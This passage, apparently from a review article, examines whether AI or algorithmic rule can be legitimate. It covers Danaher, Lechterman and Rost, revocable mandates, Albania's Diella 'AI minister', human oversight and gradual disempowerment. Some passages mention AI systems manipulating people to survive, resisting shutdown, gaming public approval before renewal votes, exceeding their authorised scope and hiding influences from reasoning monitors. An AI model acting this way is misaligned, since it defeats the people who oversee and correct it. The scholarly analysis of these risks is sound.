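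Companies and governments often have an interest in keeping such factors secret. Even without secrecy, machine-learning models form rules that their programmers may be unable to explain, and each model may depend on many other programs. Danaher wrote this in 2016, but models' decisions are still hard to explain. Rost (2026) writes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that researchers can now examine the inner workings of large commercial models, but their methods pick out individual features and don't explain whole decisions.

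A critic might say that the programmers are the real rulers. Danaher replies that even the programmers may not understand a complex system. If they do understand it, a small group of experts has power over everyone else, which is the epistocracy that Estlund objected to.

### Resist or adapt?

The writer Evgeny Morozov urges people to resist these systems by making them a political issue and even sabotaging them. Danaher doubts that this would work everywhere, since devices that collect data are so common that people stop noticing them. More importantly, he thinks people would lose too many benefits, such as smart electricity grids that make better use of renewable energy and software that can find tax evasion an understaffed tax office would miss.

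Resistance could also make some procedures less fair. Danaher cites Tal Zarsky's argument that automated selection can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. Zarsky suggests that some people dislike automation because they belong to a majority that human officials tend to favour. Danaher doesn't endorse this argument, because programmers can build their own biases into software, but he thinks careful design might reduce them. On his mixed view, a system that is harder to understand could be fairer in another respect, and people would have to weigh that gain against the loss of understanding.

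He would rather keep the benefits and find a way for people to stay involved, the most obvious being human review. An EU directive in force when he wrote gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. Crawford and Schultz proposed going further by telling people when an algorithm had targeted them, showing them the evidence and logic behind it, and letting them appeal to an impartial judge.

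Danaher objects that nobody can review a process that nobody understands. If a few experts understand it, citizens and judges will have to take their word for what it does, so review replaces rule by algorithm with rule by experts. He admits that governments already depend heavily on experts, but he regards this as a compromise that people should do away with if they can.

Danaher also considers his own earlier proposal to improve people's memory and reasoning with drugs or brain implants. Modest improvements could bring more citizens up to the level of today's ablest people, which would narrow the gap between citizens and experts. But even the ablest people can't follow a calculation with billions of components. The proposal might work if a law also limited governments to systems the ablest people could understand. Danaher thinks some combination like this is the most viable option, but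 he isn't hopeful. The technology might not arrive in time or might go only to the rich, and people would still have to learn how the systems worked.

Another proposal is "sousveillance", or watching from below, in which citizens record the people in power. Its advocate Steve Mann argues that people could then answer unfair treatment by a public office with full documentary evidence. This may help against a dishonest official, but Danaher points out that collecting data is not the same as understanding it. A complete recording of the tax office wouldn't show the teacher how a model calculated its figure.

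His last option is for each citizen to have an AI assistant that explains the government's systems. This seemed more distant in 2016 than it does now, when many people use chatbots to explain financial information. Danaher doubts that it would make citizens equal to large organisations, which have far more data, and most people would depend on somebody else to build their assistant. He also fears that it would encourage people to defer to the AI. In the human-computer chess teams he describes, top players could be a disadvantage because they second-guessed the computer too often, so a team could do better with a weaker player who deferred more.

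A defender might say that the assistant is part of the citizen's own mind, as some philosophers say of a notebook that someone relies on for memory. Danaher answers that legitimate participation requires conscious understanding, and that a person who uses a calculator doesn't consciously understand each operation. Merging human brains with the machines might provide that understanding, but this is highly speculative, and it might leave no separate individuals whose participation needed protecting.

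His doubts about assistants are less convincing than they were. A good chatbot can answer the teacher's follow-up questions at any hour, and she could compare answers from different companies' chatbots. But if nobody can explain the government's model, the chatbots might all give her a plausible account that has little to do with how the model worked.

### How much do citizens have to understand?

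*Legitimacy and automated decisions* (2022) examines Danaher's argument in light of evidence about what voters know. This evidence raises a problem for his first premise. Few taxpayers could explain how their income tax interacts with benefits and pension relief, and many members of parliament probably vote on finance bills they haven't read in full. If a law is legitimate only when the people it binds understand it, most existing laws aren't legitimate either.

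The premise is more plausible if it requires only that people could understand the decision with effort, as a determined reader could understand a judge's 200-page opinion. Rost distinguishes opaque reasoning, which people can't access or lack the tools to interpret, from incomprehensible reasoning, which they couldn't follow even with full access.

COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, was opaque because its developer claimed the method as a trade secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider its scores if they were warned about its limitations. In Rost's terms, COMPAS could inform sentences but not determine them. A legislature could require a developer to publish a simple model like this one, but publication wouldn't make an incomprehensible model understandable.

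Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that even opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads to further violations of the government's obligations and the public's rights. Suppose the tax office uses an opaque program to decide the order in which staff open the post. This wrongs nobody as long as every letter gets a timely answer. But if a similar program refuses the teacher a refund and nobody can tell her why, she loses her chance to challenge the refusal.

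Volkov adds that algorithms don't seem to be subject to these obligations in the relevant sense. The usual standards of legitimacy would therefore apply to them with less force, and anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate would need new arguments. But a government that uses an algorithm still has its own obligations. If officials must give reasons for refusing a refund, they must still do so when software makes the decision. Volkov's point matters more for an AI that rules without a human government.

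Sætra accepts that people might need political activity to flourish, and that without transparency they would have to trust the machines. He thinks these objections fail if people set society's fundamental goals and the system includes ways to control it and backups in case it goes wrong. He also suggests that rule by AI could revive democracy, presumably because citizens could spend more time arguing about what they value and less about technical details.

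That would be a real form of participation, perhaps a better one than arguing about clauses in a tax bill. But whenever citizens left a conflict between two goals unresolved, the AI would have to choose between them, and citizens could correct its choice next time only if somebody could see that it had made one.

### The algocrat and three defences of democracy

Lechterman imagines an AI that chooses the goals as well. His "algocrat" has read every digitised text, including criticism that explains how these texts overrepresent some groups. It has data about what citizens want, but decides for itself which of their preferences matter and how to resolve conflicts between them.

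Instrumentalists think democracy is justified because it tends to protect human rights, keep the peace and make people prosperous. By that standard, an AI ruler that did all this better would have a stronger claim to rule. Today's AI systems are biased and vulnerable to hackers, and more advanced ones might manipulate people to survive. But Lechterman argues that someone might solve these problems. If they were solved, consistent instrumentalists would have to regard handing power to AI as a moral obligation.

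Instrumentalists have one reason to hold back even if the algocrat isn't flawed. Rost points out that they need an independent way to tell good results from bad. Suppose the algocrat reports that child poverty has halved. People can check whether the figures are accurate, but they also need to know whether the measure still captures what they care about. If only the algocrat can judge that, they have to take its word for its own success. It might be the best ruler available without anyone being able to know it.

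A second defence of democracy is that it treats people as social equals. Rule by a king or a small elite implies that some people are wiser or worthier than others. Lechterman doubts that this defence works against the algocrat, which isn't a member of society and would not expect privileges or look down on anyone. Citizens would also have equal political power, since none of them would have any.

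This holds only if no person controls the algocrat. If a few engineers can change how it judges, they have the sort of power over everyone else that social egalitarians object to. Another version of the equality argument is harder for the algocrat to satisfy. According to Rost, the philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. The algocrat might give the teacher's interests the same weight as a banker's, but if she can't follow its reasoning, she can't tell. This version still stands, but like Danaher's argument, it relies on people's need to understand the algocrat's reasoning.

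The third defence is that democracy lets people see their laws as something they made themselves. Lechterman describes recent arguments that citizens under an algocrat could reasonably feel alienated from the society it created, even if it served them well. Improvements in AI weaken this defence the least of the three, because citizens still wouldn't be making the laws themselves under a better algocrat.

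But citizens of a democracy make its laws only indirectly. The teacher may have voted against the party that raised her taxes. A defender can say the tax is still partly her work because she belongs to the group that made it, had the same say as every other member, and can try to change it. In the same way, a choir's concert is partly the work of a singer who voted for a different programme. That seems right, but it is a weaker kind of authorship than writing a law oneself, and it may mean little to someone whose side always loses.

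Rejecting an algocrat so that adults can feel at home in their laws could also do great harm. If the algocrat would lift half a million children out of poverty and parliament would not, rejecting it means asking those children to stay poor. Lechterman says it is unclear how much weight non-alienation should have, and that many people might trade it for a large reduction in injustice. Non-alienation is a good reason to accept a government somewhat worse than an AI would be, but it is much harder to believe that it would justify avoidable suffering no matter how great.

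### What, how and who

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) criticizes arguments about automated government for often confusing several questions about power. Lazar separates these questions with three conditions. Those who govern must aim for ends they can justify (substantive justification), follow legitimate procedures, and have the authority to govern.

A government can meet any two of these conditions and fail the third. A tax system meets all three if parliament authorises it to collect money for hospitals and it follows published rules that people can challenge. If it keeps its rules secret and allows no appeals, it still has a good purpose and parliament's authority, but its procedures are not legitimate. If the company that runs it raises the top rate by two percentage points without asking parliament, the increase lacks authority, even if a fair system would charge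 the new rate and the company consulted everyone affected. If parliament follows every proper procedure but uses the tax to drive a minority out of the country, the purpose is unjustified.

The assumption that AI would make better policy implies that the system would pursue worthwhile ends, or at least pursue them effectively, but this helps only with the first condition. Lazar believes that algorithmic power can meet all three, but that it creates new difficulties for existing theories of authority and procedural legitimacy, and for the idea that governments can justify themselves without taking sides on how people should live.

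### Systems far more capable than the people they govern

People can still evaluate AI systems that forecast about as well as the best human forecasters, because they can score the forecasts. Rost asks what would happen if an AI greatly exceeded every human institution across most of the work of government. He considers a case fairly favorable to the AI, in which it has one limited job, local and national governments keep their other powers, and people can override it and must periodically renew its mandate. He also assumes that the AI at least tries to do what people ask.

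Rost thinks theories of legitimacy assume that rulers and the people they rule have roughly similar minds. John Rawls held that governments must justify their basic laws by reasons all reasonable citizens can accept. Raz held that people must be able to judge whether an authority serves them well. Neither test works if the ruler's reasoning is too complex for anyone to assess and the ruler can influence the figures people use to assess it. Making the AI reason only in ways people can follow would solve this, but he argues that it would also remove the advantage that made people want the AI.

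That last step is too quick, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. An AI might search billions of combinations of taxes and benefits for one that reduces poverty without raising the deficit. Officials could then work through the rules, test them on past incomes and explain them to the public, and nobody would need to understand how the AI searched. Rost's argument applies best to policies whose benefits people can't check even after seeing the policy, such as a reform that might produce benefits in forty years. He himself suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can judge the outcomes.

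Rost's other main concern comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who defines freedom as the absence of domination. Someone dominates a person by having uncontrolled power to interfere in her life, even without ever using it. A servant with a kind master is still unfree, because she depends on the master staying kind. Citizens would be unfree under an AI that they could not effectively challenge, even if it never treated them badly. Reformers could change a human institution's powers or replace its staff, but such changes may not help if the AI is far more capable than anyone who tries to control it.

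Human governments also contain people who object, delay and refuse. "The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance" (*The Regulatory Review*, 2025) argues that disagreement among officials helps protect a liberal state, and that the founders of the United States took such friction for granted when they designed its constitution. A finance minister who wanted to use the tax system against political opponents would need many people to cooperate, and some of them might leak the plan or resign. An AI that ran the whole system could remove that obstacle, whether or not a minister gave the order.

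Rost argues that even several separate checks on an AI would start to fail together. Suppose a court, a parliamentary committee and the press each have a 50% chance of catching a bad decision. If they work independently, all three will miss it 12.5% of the time. But if all three rely on the AI's own explanation, and none of them can catch the mistake when the explanation is misleading, they may all miss it 50% of the time, and adding a fourth check of the same kind wouldn't help.

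One alternative is to divide power among several AI systems with different objectives, which Rost thinks might help. But systems trained on similar data might still make the same mistakes. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a broader system of checks and balances between people, the state, companies and the most powerful AI systems.

Rost takes his tests from democratic theory, which partly explains why a ruler nobody understands does badly on them. He points out that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, and that central banks, for example, do fairly well on accountability. This shows that he hasn't chosen tests that everything fails, but a pure instrumentalist could still ask why a ruler should have to pass them. Rost replies that people who can't evaluate a ruler's results can't rely on them to justify the ruler. Innerarity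 (2025), in *Governance of Algorithms*, also thinks it unlikely that algorithms could legitimately take over the whole political process.

### A ten-year mandate

Good results don't give an AI the authority to rule, but democratic consent might. A country could hold a referendum on giving an AI system control of tax policy for ten years. If the campaign were fair, 70% of adults voted, and 55% of those voters said yes, would the AI have the right to tax the teacher?

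In private life, agreeing at the start is often enough. Someone who takes out a mortgage with a rate fixed for ten years can't complain in the third year that they would now prefer a different rate. But they signed the mortgage themselves, whereas the referendum also binds the 45% of voters who said no. Only 38.5% of all adults voted yes, and by the end of the ten years the result also binds everyone aged 18 to 27, none of whom was old enough to vote.

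Ordinary elections bind the losers too, and the winners often have fewer votes than this. But the losers can try to win the next election, and in the meantime they can campaign for parliament to change the law. König and Wenzelburger consider this guarantee part of the procedure itself. A fixed ten-year mandate suspends it, because neither of the two new parliaments that voters might elect in that time could change a tax rate.

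The voters would also know less than usual about what they were agreeing to. A party's manifesto is often vague, but it gives some idea of whose taxes will rise. If the AI must respond to ten years of events that nobody can foresee, voters can approve its goals and its record, but can hardly approve its decisions in advance. Some decisions would also be illegitimate even if a majority voted to allow them. If voters let the AI tax one religion more heavily than another, a court should still be able to strike down the tax.

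So a vote at the start would give the AI some authority, certainly more than if a minister had quietly installed it, but not enough to impose ten years of taxes that nobody can change. A right to revoke the mandate would make a large difference, because the AI would then hold its power on behalf of people who could take it back. If the teacher disliked her tax bill, she could campaign to end the arrangement, as she can campaign against a government. In Pettit's view, people's control over the AI would also have to work in practice.

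There is a further choice between a power that continues until someone ends it and a power that ends unless someone renews it:

| Terms of the mandate | If a majority of parliament turns against the AI in year three | If parliament can't agree on anything |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed for ten years | The AI stays until year ten | The AI stays until year ten |
| Parliament can revoke it at any time | Parliament can end it at once | The AI stays until year ten |
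| It expires every two years unless parliament renews it | Parliament can let it expire in year four | It expires at the next deadline |

If the AI's authority expires unless it is renewed, its supporters have to keep winning the argument for it, rather than its critics having to win the argument for revoking it. If revocation needs two-thirds of parliament, slightly more than a third of its members can keep the AI in power against the wishes of the rest. The Roman republic limited dictators appointed in an emergency to six months and did not let them alter the constitution. Rost recalls that Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days, but that emergency powers have tended to grow and last when there was less pressure to give them back.

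Supporters of the AI could reasonably object that making its authority easy to revoke defeats the purpose of granting it. A good tax reform may be unpopular for three years before its benefits appear, and a government facing an election could revoke the AI's authority to hand out tax cuts. Parliament could partly reduce this risk by requiring two votes six months apart, which would give people time to reconsider without taking the decision away from them. A longer delay would protect more good reforms but also keep more bad ones in place.

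Letting citizens revoke the AI's authority doesn't make its decisions easier to understand, so it leaves Danaher's objection partly unanswered. Citizens who can't tell whether the AI is doing well won't know when to dismiss it. They might judge it by their last tax bill. If its developers had trained it to keep public approval, it could then learn to cut taxes shortly before each renewal, as politicians sometimes do.

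The right to revoke the AI's mandate could also become impossible to use. If the treasury let its tax specialists go in the second year, there might be nobody left who could write a budget by the seventh, even though parliament could still legally revoke the mandate. People would keep renewing the mandate because they no longer had an alternative, and their votes would be very weak evidence of whether they accepted the AI's rule. To keep the choice open, the treasury would have to keep employing people who could set taxes, and let them practise by drafting their own full budget every year.

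## Accountability and human oversight

The right to end an AI system's mandate protects people if the whole arrangement goes wrong, but most complaints will be about a single decision. Suppose the council asks for bids to repair the roof of the teacher's school, and an AI system ranks a local builder last of six. If he thinks it made a mistake, he will want to know why it ranked him last, who is responsible, whether anyone can change the result and, if somebody rigged it, whether that person will be punished.

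### Explaining, answering, reversing and punishing

A human official who picks the winner can often explain her reasons, defend them to her manager, and withdraw the decision, and she can lose her job if she took a bribe. When an AI system does the ranking, these responsibilities are split between different people, and some may fall to no one.

Explaining a decision means giving the reasons that produced it. Answering for it means having to justify it to someone who is entitled to demand a justification and can act if it isn't good enough. Reversing it takes legal power, such as the power to cancel an award and rerun the competition. Punishment imposes a penalty on someone who did wrong.

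| | The AI system | Its maker | The minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | Can give reasons, but they may not be what produced the ranking | Can explain how it built and tested the system | Can explain the purpose and the rules, but probably not the ranking |
| Answer | Can reply to questions, but has no office to lose | Answers to the government under its contract, and to the courts | Answers to parliament and voters |
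| Reverse | Can produce a new ranking | Can correct the software | Can order a new evaluation, if the law allows it |
| Face punishment | No | Yes, through fines or prosecution | Yes, through dismissal or, for a crime, prosecution |

People could switch the system off to prevent it from repeating the mistake, but that isn't much of a punishment. The threat wouldn't make the system behave better unless its developers had given it a reason to avoid being switched off, and that reason might also lead it to resist when people needed to stop it.

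The minister can owe the builder an explanation and a fresh evaluation even if she never saw the ranking and did nothing wrong, just as ministers answer for the mistakes of officials they have never met. Punishing her is harder to justify unless she was at fault, for example because she ignored a warning that the system marked down small firms.

A builder bidding for a council contract is worst off if everyone responsible for the AI system that ranks the bids can blame someone else. The council says it followed the system, the system's maker says the council used it for contracts it wasn't designed for, and the minister says experts had approved it. All three may be telling the truth. Before the system ranks any bids, a government can prevent this by naming one official who must answer for every award.

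### Albania's AI minister

Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people obtain official documents on e-Albania, the government's online portal. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that it would join his cabinet. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, he said it would manage and award all public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts, and make them completely free of corruption. The government didn't explain how people would supervise it or stop anyone from manipulating it.

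The people who write an AI system, supply its data and maintain it can be bribed, even if the software can't. Kayser-Bril argues in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that an AI nobody can audit could even make corruption safer, because people could alter its code or training data to favour a company without leaving a trace.

Diella had predecessors, none very successful. In 2017 a Russian YouTuber organised a petition to put Alisa, a virtual assistant, on the ballot for the next presidential election. Researchers in New Zealand then introduced SAM, a chatbot they presented as a representative for the future, but the project went quiet two years before the next general election. Andrew Gray, who promised to use the Polis platform to become a "superhuman" member of parliament, won 99 votes in a by-election in northern England in 2023. Victor Miller, who claimed to be putting AI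 on the ballot, got 327 of about 11,500 votes for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024. Romania's government introduced an "AI councillor" called Ion in 2023 to summarise what citizens wanted, but Kayser-Bril reports that the prime minister's live conversation with it was staged.

Diella's legal position was weaker than its title suggested. Two presidential decrees, of 12 and 15 September 2025, appointed Rama and his cabinet and made him responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". According to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, meaning a human being. On 18 September, parliament watched a video in which the avatar said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members shouted and banged on their desks, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25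 minutes. A month later, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real role in decisions.

The decrees named someone to answer for the system as a whole. But a builder who loses a tender needs to know who is responsible for that award, and according to Vanguardia's *Diella, la primera ‘ministra’ en Albania de IA contra la corrupción* (2026), the government never named anyone legally responsible for Diella's decisions. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, has sued the government, saying she agreed to portray an assistant, not a minister. She couldn't have sued Diella, which has no legal personality. The government denies misusing her likeness.

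Prosecutors were investigating the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which developed Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI and still runs it. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. By August 2026 they had charged the agency's director, her deputy and two owners of technology companies, but had not indicted anyone. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and Vanguardia reported in September that there was no sign that anyone had used Diella itself to break the rules.

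The people accused of rigging tenders ran the agency that would maintain Diella, which weakens the idea that software takes corruptible people out of procurement. The allegations are unproven, and they don't show that Diella would judge bids badly.

Diella's role in tenders was also still unclear almost a year after the announcement, according to a September 2026 investigation by BIRN, a network of journalists in the Balkans, cited by Vanguardia. The head of Albania's procurement agency, Reida Kashta, told BIRN that the project was still in development and that its technical specifications had only just been finished. According to Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*, Rama has said that experts wrote 450 pages of specifications, that the World Bank approved them, and that the government was ready to start building.

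Official start dates conflict. On 30 March, in NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026), Rama said the reform should be complete in 2027. Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated government announcement, gives the economy minister's target as autumn of the following year. On 7 October, Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) reported her as saying that use would begin that autumn. These statements may refer to different things, such as a first AI tool and a finished system. But autumn 2026 can't be right for the full system, because in November the government was only ready to start building it.

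### What the court and the government decided

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that mention Diella. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial body without a basis in the constitution. According to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up*, they also objected to delegating public tasks to something that cannot take responsibility for its choices.

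The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports that the court held it could not review the decrees because they addressed one person, Rama, and didn't lay down general rules. It also held that the members had no standing to bring the case as a dispute over constitutional powers. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out that the court therefore never decided whether Diella's appointment was constitutional.

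The judges described Diella as a tool that processes data in tenders and cannot act independently. They said that using such a tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, so responsibility stays with the body or official that holds the power by law. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court also called for a clear legal framework, human oversight and a way to suspend a system if its data might have been manipulated.

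According to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court found that the rules on eligibility for office and incompatible roles don't apply to Diella because it is a computer program. It can therefore have the title of minister without meeting the conditions. Two dissenting judges thought the court should have considered the merits, because a minister must be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility, and presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image.

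By November the government had moved closer to the court's position. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* says that technology will support every stage of procurement but people will make the decisions. Yet in the same speech, Rama said that Diella would supervise the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of bids. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports his plan for a second system, Gjoni, and his promise that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand, which he admitted was a change from the original idea. In 24 Ore's *Rama*, he still describes procurement run entirely by AI as a dream that his government is working on.

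Rama also said that contracts negotiated directly, without competition, had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. If that is right, human administrators achieved it under ordinary laws, since the new system didn't exist yet. But the figure can't rule out corruption, because someone can choose the winner of a tender in advance even if it attracts six bids.

### A person who can overrule the machine

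If Diella helps write the specification, calculates the price limit and scores the bids, an official may still sign the award but have little left to decide. The protection that signature offers depends on how many mistakes the official catches and how many they add.

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a week and gets 50 of them wrong. An official who reviews all 1,000 in a 40-hour week has less than two and a half minutes for each. She catches 40% of the mistakes but overturns 2% of the correct decisions.

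| | Correct decisions | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | 950 | 50 |
| Changed by the official | 19 | 20 |
| Mistakes after review | 19 | 30 |

A week's work reduces the total from 50 mistakes to 49. She would do better with more time or better information, but might do worse if she had automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence suggests it is wrong. Shaw and Nave's participants followed a chatbot's wrong answers even when paid to be accurate, though officials may be more careful with decisions in their own field.

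Another risk is selective adherence, in which people follow a machine's advice when it fits their expectations or stereotypes and ignore it otherwise. Suppose the system wrongly rejects 20 established firms and 20 new ones. An official who distrusts new firms corrects the decisions for 15 established firms but only five new ones. She has halved the number of mistakes, but most of the remaining ones affect new firms, which the system had treated no worse than established ones. Her employer would miss this disparity if it counted only how often she overruled the machine.

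Appeals may be a better use of her time. Suppose 100 people complain about the same 1,000 decisions, 30 of them with good reason. She now has 24 minutes for each complaint. If she catches 80% of the mistakes and wrongly overturns 10% of the correct decisions, she fixes 24 mistakes and adds seven, which reduces the total from 50 to 33. But 20 people with good reason to complain never did, and they may be the ones who understand the system least or don't have time.

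Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when a government relies on the people affected to find an automated system's mistakes. In the second half of the 2010s, the government used automated calculations to reclaim money from people who had received welfare benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing. The calculation treated her as if she had earned the average, A$1,000 a fortnight, while she was out of work. It could therefore produce a debt even though she had reported her income correctly.

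The government often left people to disprove these debts with payslips that were several years old. In 2019 it conceded in court that a debt based on this averaging was unlawful, and a royal commission reported on the scheme in 2023. The calculation involved no machine learning and was easy to explain, but that didn't help people until someone with the power to stop it accepted that it was wrong.

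A requirement for human oversight can also do harm. It may reassure a government enough to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected, and then shift the blame for the system's mistakes to a junior official who has two minutes to catch each one. This may suit ministers. One who would never order officials to refuse valid claims might still tell a system to cut spending by 5% and not ask how.

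The European Union's AI Act specifies what oversight involves. For systems it classes as high-risk, developers must make it possible for people to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties are not yet in force. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), a law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

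DW overstated the Act's requirements when it said that a person must sign off on every algorithm that influences public administration. Public procurement isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the oversight duties might not cover Diella even if Albania joined the EU. The Act also doesn't set a minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch. A government could measure the share an official catches by occasionally slipping known mistakes into her work and counting how many she finds, provided it removes them before they affect anybody.

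### Lessons from administrative law

Parliaments already give power to bodies that know more than they do. A food safety agency understands contamination better than most legislators or judges, but it may also develop its own aims, for instance by growing too close to the companies it regulates. Administrative law sets the rules for empowering and controlling such agencies. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on American administrative law to ask when people should let AI help decide how to govern AI. He calls his analysis preliminary, but most of it applies equally well to delegating decisions about tenders and taxes.

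**A bounded mandate.** In the United States, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its work, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a major question. "Get good value" would be a poor mandate for the system that ranks the roofing bids. "Reject any bid that fails the safety standard, then give price a weight of 70% and speed 30%" leaves the system much less discretion. But this rule also gives up some of the benefit of a capable system, which might have factored in that the cheapest roof would need replacing in ten years. Caputo suggests keeping some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, largely under human control.

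A mandate is useful only if the system keeps to it. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI found the problem before release, but a government that buys a system might not be able to run such tests itself. It can reduce the risk by limiting what the system can access as well as what it is told to do. If the ranking software cannot sign contracts or edit the register of companies, it matters less whether it would obey an order not to.

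Judges can check whether an agency gave reasons and considered all the evidence, even if they don't know whether it set the right limit for a chemical. The agency must give the reasons it actually acted on and can't invent better ones afterwards. A language model can produce a plausible justification for almost any ranking, so requiring reasons would achieve little unless someone tested them.

Software makes one such test easy. Suppose the system's stated reason for ranking the builder last is that he had completed only two similar roofs. The council can change "two" to "twelve", keep everything else the same, and rerun the evaluation. If he still comes last, his lack of experience was not enough to explain the result. The council can then change his address or the size of his firm. A human official couldn't repeat her decision like this, because she would remember the first version. The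 test can miss a factor that matters only in combination with another, and trying every combination would take a long time.

Caputo thinks researchers may eventually give people more insight into an AI's reasons than they have ever had into an agency's. One useful method is to monitor the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but that reasoning may leave out something that influenced the answer.

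American courts used to defer to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear laws. The Supreme Court ended this practice in 2024 because, according to Caputo, it thought agencies had too much freedom and too little oversight. It would make sense to limit deference to AI in a similar way. A judge could accept a system's estimate of how long a roof will last but decide for herself what the law means by "equal treatment of bidders".

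Agencies also have to publish proposed rules and consider the public's comments. If the council published its scoring rules before the competition, the builder could point out that requiring five years of public contracts would exclude every new firm. The council would then hear about the problem while it was still easy to fix. For decisions about dividing resources, Caputo suggests requiring explanations, and a person's approval for very large changes. This would make better use of an official's attention than asking her to approve everything.

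**Revocation.** A legislature can take back the power it gave an agency, and a council can stop using software to rank bids, but neither step undoes decisions already made. If the software ranked bids for a roofing contract, the winner may have finished the roof by the time the council withdraws it. EU procurement law usually requires a gap of at least ten days between announcing a winner and signing the contract, so that losing bidders can object. A delay like this is particularly useful for automated decisions, because a system can make thousands of them before a court hears the first complaint.

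Agencies differ from AI systems in ways that may weaken the comparison. Administrative law works partly because agencies employ people who can lose their jobs, know right from wrong and sometimes tell a journalist when their employer breaks the law. But Caputo notes that algorithms are often easier to correct than people once someone has found the problem. If a court found a flaw in one ranking, it could have the flaw fixed in every council that uses the software, whereas officials in a hundred offices might carry on as before.

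### Losing control gradually

All these safeguards apply to one delegation at a time. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) warn that people could lose control through many small delegations, each of them reasonable, and call this "gradual disempowerment". On this view, it could happen without an AI seizing power or a parliament voting to give it up.

A council might begin by letting AI summarise bids to save time. The summaries are good, so it lets the AI score the bids too. Officials then get less practice at judging bids, which makes their own scores worse and the AI's look better by comparison. Companies start using AI to write longer and more complicated bids, which only another AI can read in time. If the council wanted to go back, it would face higher costs and slower decisions than its neighbours. Each step makes sense to the people who take it, but by the end they can no longer do the job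 or easily check how the AI does it.

Governments have had to give ordinary people some attention because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI did most of this work, people would have less to withhold from a government that ignored them. They could still vote, but they would find it harder to enforce the result against rulers who didn't need their cooperation.

Small losses of oversight could add up. Suppose each delegation leaves officials with 95% of their previous ability to find and correct mistakes. The first loss would be hard to notice, but after 20 delegations they would have only about 36% (0.95²⁰) of their original ability. This assumes that every delegation does some damage and that nobody repairs it, which is the main point in dispute.

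*Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) gives evidence that the first part of the process has begun. It describes AI entering American government through many separate uses, largely without the public's notice or consent. Insurers use algorithms to approve or deny care for people on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. Some judges consult chatbots about the meaning of words, and may have no duty to disclose it. About a fifth of state legislative staff reported using AI by the end of 2024, and another two-fifths were considering it.

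People can use AI widely without losing control. Schneier and Sanders don't expect AI to govern people fully anytime soon, and they think its effect depends on who uses it and for what. A legislator who drafts a bill with AI instead of relying on a lobbyist may gain control. Governments have also delegated work to specialists for centuries, and this has often made them more capable. For example, a finance minister with a statistics office knows far more about the economy than she could learn by collecting the data herself.

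Defenders of the argument can reply that statisticians are citizens too, with families who pay taxes and use hospitals. That does distinguish them from AI systems, but it doesn't show that human control must decline. Governments can also change course, as Australia did when it abandoned Robodebt after court challenges. By then, though, many people had paid debts they didn't owe, and the scheme was simple enough for lawyers to show what was wrong with it. A government might find it harder to abandon a system that dozens of others depended on.

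The most serious objection is that the argument, as it stands, counts against almost any long series of sensible changes. To be useful, it has to identify which delegations are dangerous. The most likely candidates are those that affect people's ability to notice and undo the others, such as auditing, hearing appeals, investigating corruption and training new officials. An AI that ranks bids for school roofs can do limited harm while people can still audit it. If the council also lets AI choose which rankings to audit and decide a builder's appeal, mistakes in the ranking could go unnoticed for years, even though each new use looks no more important than the first.

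## What citizens say they would accept

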